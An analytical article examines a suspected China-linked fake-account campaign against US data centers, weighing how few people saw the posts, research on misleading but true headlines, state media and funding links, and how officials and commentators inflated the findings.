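Their experiments had 18,725 participants. The researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured whether they still intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine could damage someone's health. The researchers then used other participants' ratings and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links popular on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout. They combined each prediction with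 the number of people who had seen the link.

False stories were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that stories flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers received 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of the Facebook links it examined. One headline from a respected news organisation, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, although the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

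A true but suggestive story can change more minds than a false one if it reaches more people. If a million people see a false story and it changes the minds of 2 percent of them, it affects 20,000 people. A true but suggestive story that changes the minds of only 0.5 percent, but reaches 50 million, affects 250,000. Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines had reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation had. The total reduction was about 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 3 million people by what Allen called a "back-of-the-envelope estimate".

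These figures are somewhat uncertain because the experiments measured what people said they intended to do after seeing a headline, and a model estimated the effects of the thousands of untested headlines. The difference in audience is much more certain because it comes from Facebook's own data.

The study gives only partial reason to worry about campaigns like Data Center Bandwagon. It found that true stories, though less persuasive than false ones, did more harm because tens of millions of people saw them. The operators copied this kind of material, but almost nobody saw their posts. If a misleading headline about PJM's auction affected anyone's opinion, the newspapers that printed it were probably more responsible than the accounts that shared it. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, advises journalists to ask whether a headline is likely to mislead readers as well as whether it is false.

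In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues examined how people reuse true stories. They matched Twitter data from May 2018 to November 2021 to American voter records to build a panel of 1.6 million users. They then compared articles from reliable outlets that people tended to share alongside fake news with other articles from the same outlets. The articles shared alongside fake news were significantly more likely to contain storylines that also appeared in misinformation. This is consistent with people using respectable sources to support misleading claims, although sharing patterns cannot show what each person intended.

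The campaign's operators also relied on a newspaper's credibility. Goel and colleagues studied cases in which true articles supported storylines common in false articles, but the campaign's main storyline, that data centers were raising household bills in PJM's region, was mostly right.

Yi's study suggests that messages which mislead in this way are common and hard for software to detect. Yi collected public messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated and found that most of the misleading ones exaggerated, left things out, or encouraged a conclusion the facts did not support, rather than relying on fabrication. The sample overstates how common such messages are, because fact-checkers pick claims that look suspicious. Yi also tested five AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a short version of each message. The models often identified the impression a reader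 would get, but were much worse at identifying how the message misled, particularly when something was missing. A model given only a post about capacity prices cannot detect that the post left out the source article's discussion of permits.

### Two earlier campaigns

In 2022, a pro-China network that researchers call Spamouflage or DRAGONBRIDGE attacked companies that planned to produce rare earths outside China. These metals are used in magnets and electronics. According to OpenAI, the network's fake accounts first disparaged Lynas Rare Earths over a planned processing plant in Texas. After announcements about new production in North America, they turned to Appia Rare Earths & Uranium, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth. The security company Mandiant reported that some of the accounts had posed as Texans worried about the Lynas plant's effects on health and the environment.

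People near a planned rare earths plant can have good reasons to worry about its waste, as people in Maryland can about their electricity bills. In both campaigns, the operators pretended to share a plausible local concern. The motive was clearer in the 2022 campaign about rare earths, because China dominated that market and the accounts attacked competitors by name. Both Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute concluded that the aim was to damage those companies' reputations. OpenAI compares that campaign to the false stories about its own data. Those stories are a closer match than the electricity posts, which do not name any company in the examples published so far.

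In the other, better-known precedent, Russian operators joined arguments about Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence toward Black Americans. As DiResta writes, Russia had not created the conflict over race and policing. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg, ran some accounts that posed as Black activists and others that posed as supporters of the police, and many of the incidents they posted about were real. Because the agency took both sides, it plainly did not care which one won, so its purpose was easier to infer than that of the China-linked campaign. No published post from the Chinese accounts defended data centers, unless one counts the puzzling hashtag #datacentersuccess.

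### Does it matter who said it?

One can reasonably object that a true claim is no worse when its source is foreign and hidden. PJM's capacity price is the same whether a retired teacher in Ohio or a contractor in China posts it. A state commission deciding how much data centers should pay for new power lines ought to reach the same decision either way. Rejecting the claim because of its source would be a logical mistake, and it would cost households money if the claim is right.

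Hiding one's name is not always wrong. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US Constitution in newspaper essays signed "Publius". Readers could judge the arguments without knowing who had written them.

Unlike the three men who shared the name Publius, the operators used many names to make one team look like many people. Suppose a woman in Maryland reads ten comments from supposed neighbors who say that data centers have raised their bills. If the neighbors are real, she learns something about how many people around her are affected and angry. If one team wrote all ten comments, she learns nothing about her neighbors, even if every comment is right about the auction. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) lists 48 strategies of misinformation, including the bandwagon effect, in which people accept a claim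 because many others seem to believe it. It finds the bandwagon effect about as common as missing context.

A false name also makes omissions harder to notice, even when the stated facts are accurate. Someone reading a study paid for by Amazon knows to look for costs it may have left out, but has less reason to wonder whether a complaint that seems to come from a neighbor leaves out permitting delays or the price cap.

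Many Americans did blame data centers for their electricity bills, so a reader who concluded from the posts that the opinion was widespread would have been correct. The campaign misled readers mainly about who was writing the posts. That is still a deception, but a smaller one than making an opinion that hardly anyone holds look popular.

The campaign did not need to hide its source if it only wanted to make the argument. According to a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a state-owned Chinese newspaper published a satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and wrote in English that AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. American readers could see whose newspaper it was and decide how much that mattered.

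## How few people saw the posts, and how the exposure was used

X's announcement of 27 August 2026 had 3.2 million views by the time TNW covered it. X attached screenshots of the campaign's posts, including a comic strip titled "Data centers get subsidized while we foot the bill!", according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The cartoons almost certainly reached far more people through the announcement than when the accounts posted them in January.

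### What OpenAI found about reach

OpenAI wrote in June that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. An operation breaks out when people with no connection to it share its posts. "We didn't see any signs that they succeeded," Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to NPR. OpenAI published no view or follower counts for the posts about data centers.

OpenAI thought the case still mattered because it showed Chinese operators testing arguments against American AI infrastructure. That is a fair reason to publish, but the operators can't have learned much about Americans from posts that almost nobody saw.

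Researchers often describe reach with the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations by how far their material spreads. Nimmo devised it in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breakout on any |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
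| Four | Mainstream news organisations repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

OpenAI's report rates only one group, Tech and Tariffs, which it puts in Category One. Most of that group's posts drew little or no response. SlashGear also applied the rating to the cartoons about electricity, but those came from Data Center Bandwagon, which OpenAI did not rate. Data Center Bandwagon might belong in Category Two instead, because OpenAI wrote that its output went onto multiple platforms, and Category Two covers operations that do so without breaking out anywhere. In either category, hardly anyone outside the operation shares the material.

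### What X left out

X said its safety team had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not give figures for engagement or reach, explain why it suspected China, or say what the other accounts were doing.

DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme in a much larger spam operation. If the operation's other accounts advertised miracle diets, its owner may sell posts to anyone who pays. If they posted about a dozen other American political disputes, data centers were one of its many political topics. X is not known to have answered the question.

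X wrote that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but Axios could not tell what it had done about these accounts. Darren Linvill found the 90 posts in an archive of suspended accounts, so X had already suspended at least some of the accounts, perhaps seven months before it announced the discovery.

Outsiders used to be able to check such claims. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave researchers the posts of six inauthentic networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta's team at Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 percent, had no likes. Yet the most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, such as likes and reposts. The missing figures for X's 200 accounts matter because a network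 can have one post that many people see even if most of its posts get no likes.

### What outside researchers found

Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, came closest to an independent audit. He identified 90 posts with the hashtag #capacityauction, which he had noticed in X's screenshots, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He called the episode a "non-story" and, according to TNW, told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

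His evidence doesn't quite show that. People often read a post without responding to it, so an account with no engagement may still have had a few readers. He searched for one hashtag on one platform and found 59 accounts, about 30 percent of the 200 that X counted. If each of the 59 posted at least twice, as his spreadsheet indicates, they wrote at least 118 posts, so the search probably missed some. Searching suspended accounts also skews the sample toward failures, because an account that X catches within days has little time to gain followers. An account that X did not catch might have done better, but nobody has identified one yet.

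Facebook is a larger gap because the operators had written a detailed plan for it. Graphika monitors Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms. According to WIRED, Graphika analyst Dina Sadek said in June that the company had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that commented on many social issues and mentioned American technology companies only occasionally. The other was a set of Facebook pages that used AI-generated images to attack data centers. Their administrators were often in Bangladesh, and Sadek thought the pages might exist only to make money.

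Pro-AI groups also pointed to such pages in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). One was "Indiana Life", a page run from Bangladesh that repeatedly warned that data centers would harm the state. It had 44,000 followers, probably far more than any account in Linvill's data. The groups' other examples included posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and two of the posts were based on real news or a real remark. None of these locations is evidence of Chinese government involvement, and the groups admitted that they could not say how many posts came from China or its proxies.

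DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact," so politicians can't use the number of accounts to measure how much Americans' opinions have changed. She still thinks platforms should remove failed networks, because an account that survives can slowly build up credibility.

### The accusation came first

Investors and officials were blaming China for opposition to data centers weeks before OpenAI published anything about the campaign. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese and American technology policy, was already responding to this theory in early May in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). Later that month, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda". At another event, he blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". On the podcast All-In, the fund manager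 Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party.

Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor and television personality behind Stratos, a planned data center in Utah, went further, saying he had received "tens of thousands" of comments on Instagram and X from the same batch of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. He called China's role "an irrefutable fact", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative*. DiResta explains that platforms generally don't share users' IP addresses, and O'Leary has not said how he got them. Neither he nor Burgum offered concrete evidence.

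O'Leary also called two organisations in Utah "cells" working for the Chinese government. One, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in most of the previous decade. It responded to the accusation with a mock fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle. The other, Elevate Strategies, helps Democrats run for office. "Nobody pays us to make any content, let alone any foreign government," Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner there, told NPR.

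O'Leary had said that "millions, hundreds of millions of dollars" were behind his opponents. His firm supported this with a website about the groups' tax filings. But in the Washington Post article *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration*, Halper found that the foreign-linked money that could have paid for the fight came to tens of thousands of dollars. A $460,000 donation listed on the site had gone toward a failed Senate campaign in 2022. Nonprofits that O'Leary accused have since sued him, according to Deseret News.

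Halper also talked to Kyle Schmidt, a three-time Donald Trump voter who organized his neighbors against a Google data center outside Tulsa, Oklahoma. Schmidt called the talk of a foreign plot "gaslighting 101". The group was paying for its lawsuit with small donations raised by knocking on doors and holding a barbecue in a parking lot. Its one large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000.

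### State media

Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute on 18 May 2026, makes a better version of the argument that does not depend on bots. It describes three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits funded from Shanghai, and foreign billionaires. The report relied mostly on public records and appeared more than three weeks before OpenAI's. The institute promotes cryptocurrency and the building of computing infrastructure in the United States, so it also has a stake in the dispute.

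State media have staff, budgets and an established audience, and X does not suspend them after two posts. In October 2025, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a spike in American energy prices. In March 2026, the newspaper China Daily ran the headline "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". Chinese state media were publishing the campaign's main theme openly before and after the fake accounts tried it. The institute adds that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers, which makes the concern for American ratepayers look insincere.

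On 9 July, The New York Times reported that Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, had found scores of articles and social media posts that year in which China, Russia and, to a lesser extent, Iran tried to turn data centers into "a domestic fracture point". The report's opening paragraphs, reproduced in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, also describe one of the comic strips that OpenAI had traced to China. It showed a tycoon with a cigar and bags of cash, and was designed to look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. If so, the operators falsely attributed the comic to the outlet, which is more deceptive than linking to its article. The Times wrote that the effect on public opinion "remains to be seen".

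Scores of items in half a year is a small number compared with American coverage of the same subject. Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of American division over AI rather than starting it. WIRED similarly noted that the institute's examples covered trends American outlets had already reported many times. State media may well reach more people than the bots did, since the bots reached almost nobody. But nobody has shown that China Daily shaped many Americans' views of data centers, and readers could learn much the same thing from their local paper and their electricity bills.

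### The funding links

The nonprofits in the institute's second channel receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai. According to a Fox News review that the institute cites, he directed about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups in his network published material closely aligned with Chinese government positions and supplied about a quarter of the antiwar group CodePink's budget. In January 2026, CodePink published an article against AI data centers that named two Meta sites, one in Louisiana and one in Wyoming.

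These links deserve more attention than 90 posts that few people saw. The groups receive money from a funder who lives in China and shares many of its government's positions, and they have members who can attend a council meeting. CodePink called the claim that it speaks for China "false and defamatory". It also said data centers were not one of its main concerns, though it had posted a video about the Utah project.

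The Bitcoin Policy Institute looked for local effects in its second report, published in June. The companion site, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, counts 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which the institute calls the political arm of Singham's network. It puts the stalled investment at about $23.6 billion. By comparison, Data Center Watch had counted 833 opposition groups in March. A project may also have stalled for other reasons, even where the party campaigned against it. Masley, who is sympathetic to building data centers, accepts that groups sharing leaders with the party helped block them in one or two places, but "with the help of lots of angry locals".

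The third channel involves the most money and has the weakest connection to China. The institute writes that foreign-linked charities have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and it names the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded, as the main donors. It also cites the American Energy Institute, a group that promotes fossil fuels, for a more relevant figure of $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups that oppose data centers. Those donors were mostly Swiss, British and Danish.

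Even the $39 million supports all of those groups' work, and according to Halper, they typically spend a fraction of their resources on data centers. If a group spends 5 percent of its budget on data centers, a general grant of $1 million supports $50,000 of that work. The Wyss Foundation said it "does not provide funding to block or oppose data centers".

The institute also finds it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium 107 days after more than 230 organisations had demanded one in an open letter. A letter with that many signatories has to be coordinated, but American groups often ask sympathetic lawmakers for a bill and get one without any foreign government being involved. The institute calls a Senate panel on AI risk, where two of the four speakers had Chinese government ties, the culmination of the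 influence campaign. Sanders held that panel a month after introducing the bill, so the panel can't have inspired the bill.

### The requests for investigations

On 4 June, three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chair, Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence by 18 June. Guthrie spoke of a "disinformation campaign". *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) states that the reports the committee cited "do not establish direct coordination" between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. When asked on 4 June whether he worried that China was funding the movement, Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it."

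Six days later, on the day OpenAI published its findings, Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. His letter cites only published sources, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and the 2023 New York Times article about Singham, although The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had "disclosed" a covert Chinese effort. He also wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". The institute traces that phrase to a Delhi police charge sheet in a case against an Indian news outlet, which sets out allegations that a court may or may not accept.

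Lance Gooden (2026) and five other House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department on 21 July to ask whether any groups should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. They cited OpenAI's report, but their list of concerns came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The act covers people who do political work in the United States at the direction or request of a foreign principal, such as a government, so a group does not become China's agent merely by agreeing with China.

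Most of these accusations therefore draw on the same report. O'Leary used a graphic from it in his video, and Guthrie, Cotton and Gooden all relied on it. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* combines its claims about Singham with the comic strips from OpenAI's report. Someone who heard all five might think that five independent sources agreed.

None of the requests is known to have produced a public finding that Beijing directed a local group. Gooden's letter cites a Fox News report of 29 June that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. That investigation covers his whole network, not only its work on data centers. When Cotton wrote in June, nobody in the network had faced charges under the foreign agents law. In late August, Axios and TNW could still report only that the House committee had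 asked for its briefing.

### How the story grew

Others retold OpenAI's cautious findings in bolder terms. OpenAI had said the operators likely worked for a private company with provincial government clients. Five days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited the same report when it described "operators working on behalf of Beijing" in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026).

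X's larger numbers led others to make larger claims. Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, wrote that the bots had pushed "viral claims", although X had said nothing about reach. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* refers to "thousands of followers". Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah who founded a nonprofit that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News, "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." He was counting every account in the farm as an opponent of data centers, which X had not done.

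Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, also used the finding. He said that China and other adversaries were running "multiple psyop operations" to divide Americans, "And it has been working", according to the Washington Free Beacon. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, replied "true". Shaun Maguire of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that the negative sentiment "started with China". But the campaign's known posts date from January 2026, more than two years after voters in Cascade Locks recalled two port officials over a data center.

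Several people who believe there is a Chinese campaign still reject Maguire's conclusion. Stewart said that telling a community it had been duped by China was "not going to work", and that some of its concerns were real. Lyman called the opposition "otherwise an organic opposition movement" whose anger China was magnifying. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought propaganda led by the Chinese Communist Party was a real problem, but warned that telling Americans the Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

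The accused groups see the accusations as an attempt to avoid the subject. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA told Axios that any corporation facing legitimate criticism points to "outside agitators". Food & Water Watch, which organised the moratorium letter, describes the contest as "us versus Big Tech" in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026). The group exaggerates too, writing that opponents had "defeated and canceled" more than $130 billion of projects in 2026. That figure matches Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter, which includes projects that were only delayed.

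Ben Green, who studies information policy at the University of Michigan, objected to the theory. He told Rogelberg that if China could shift American opinion this far, it would probably use that power on other things too. DiResta compares the episode to 2016, when some on the left blamed "Russian bots" for opinions that many Americans sincerely held.

### Companies that need data centers

OpenAI and the AI business of Musk, who owns X, both depend on data centers and benefit if the public comes to associate opposition to them with China. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's finding echoed recent statements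 by others in the industry.

OpenAI's conflict of interest is a weak reason to doubt that the posts existed or that they failed. Linvill found the posts in his own archive. If OpenAI had wanted to blame China for the opposition, it probably would not have announced that the campaign had no visible effect, or sent Nimmo to tell reporters that the debate already existed. OpenAI had also published reports on Chinese influence operations before data centers became a national controversy, so the timing in June may be a coincidence.

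The attribution to China deserves more caution, because outsiders have not seen the prompts, the work reports or the login records. OpenAI described its evidence, while X offered only the word "suspected". The companies also chose what to look for. Neither disclosure covers inauthentic accounts that support data centers, and outsiders cannot tell whether none exist or nobody searched. Capelouto mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Those influencers were real people, so the case is different, but it shows that money and hidden motives are not confined to one side.

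X could settle many of these questions by giving independent researchers the posts and follower counts of the 200 accounts. Twitter gave researchers similar data in 2022, covering more than 700,000 tweets.
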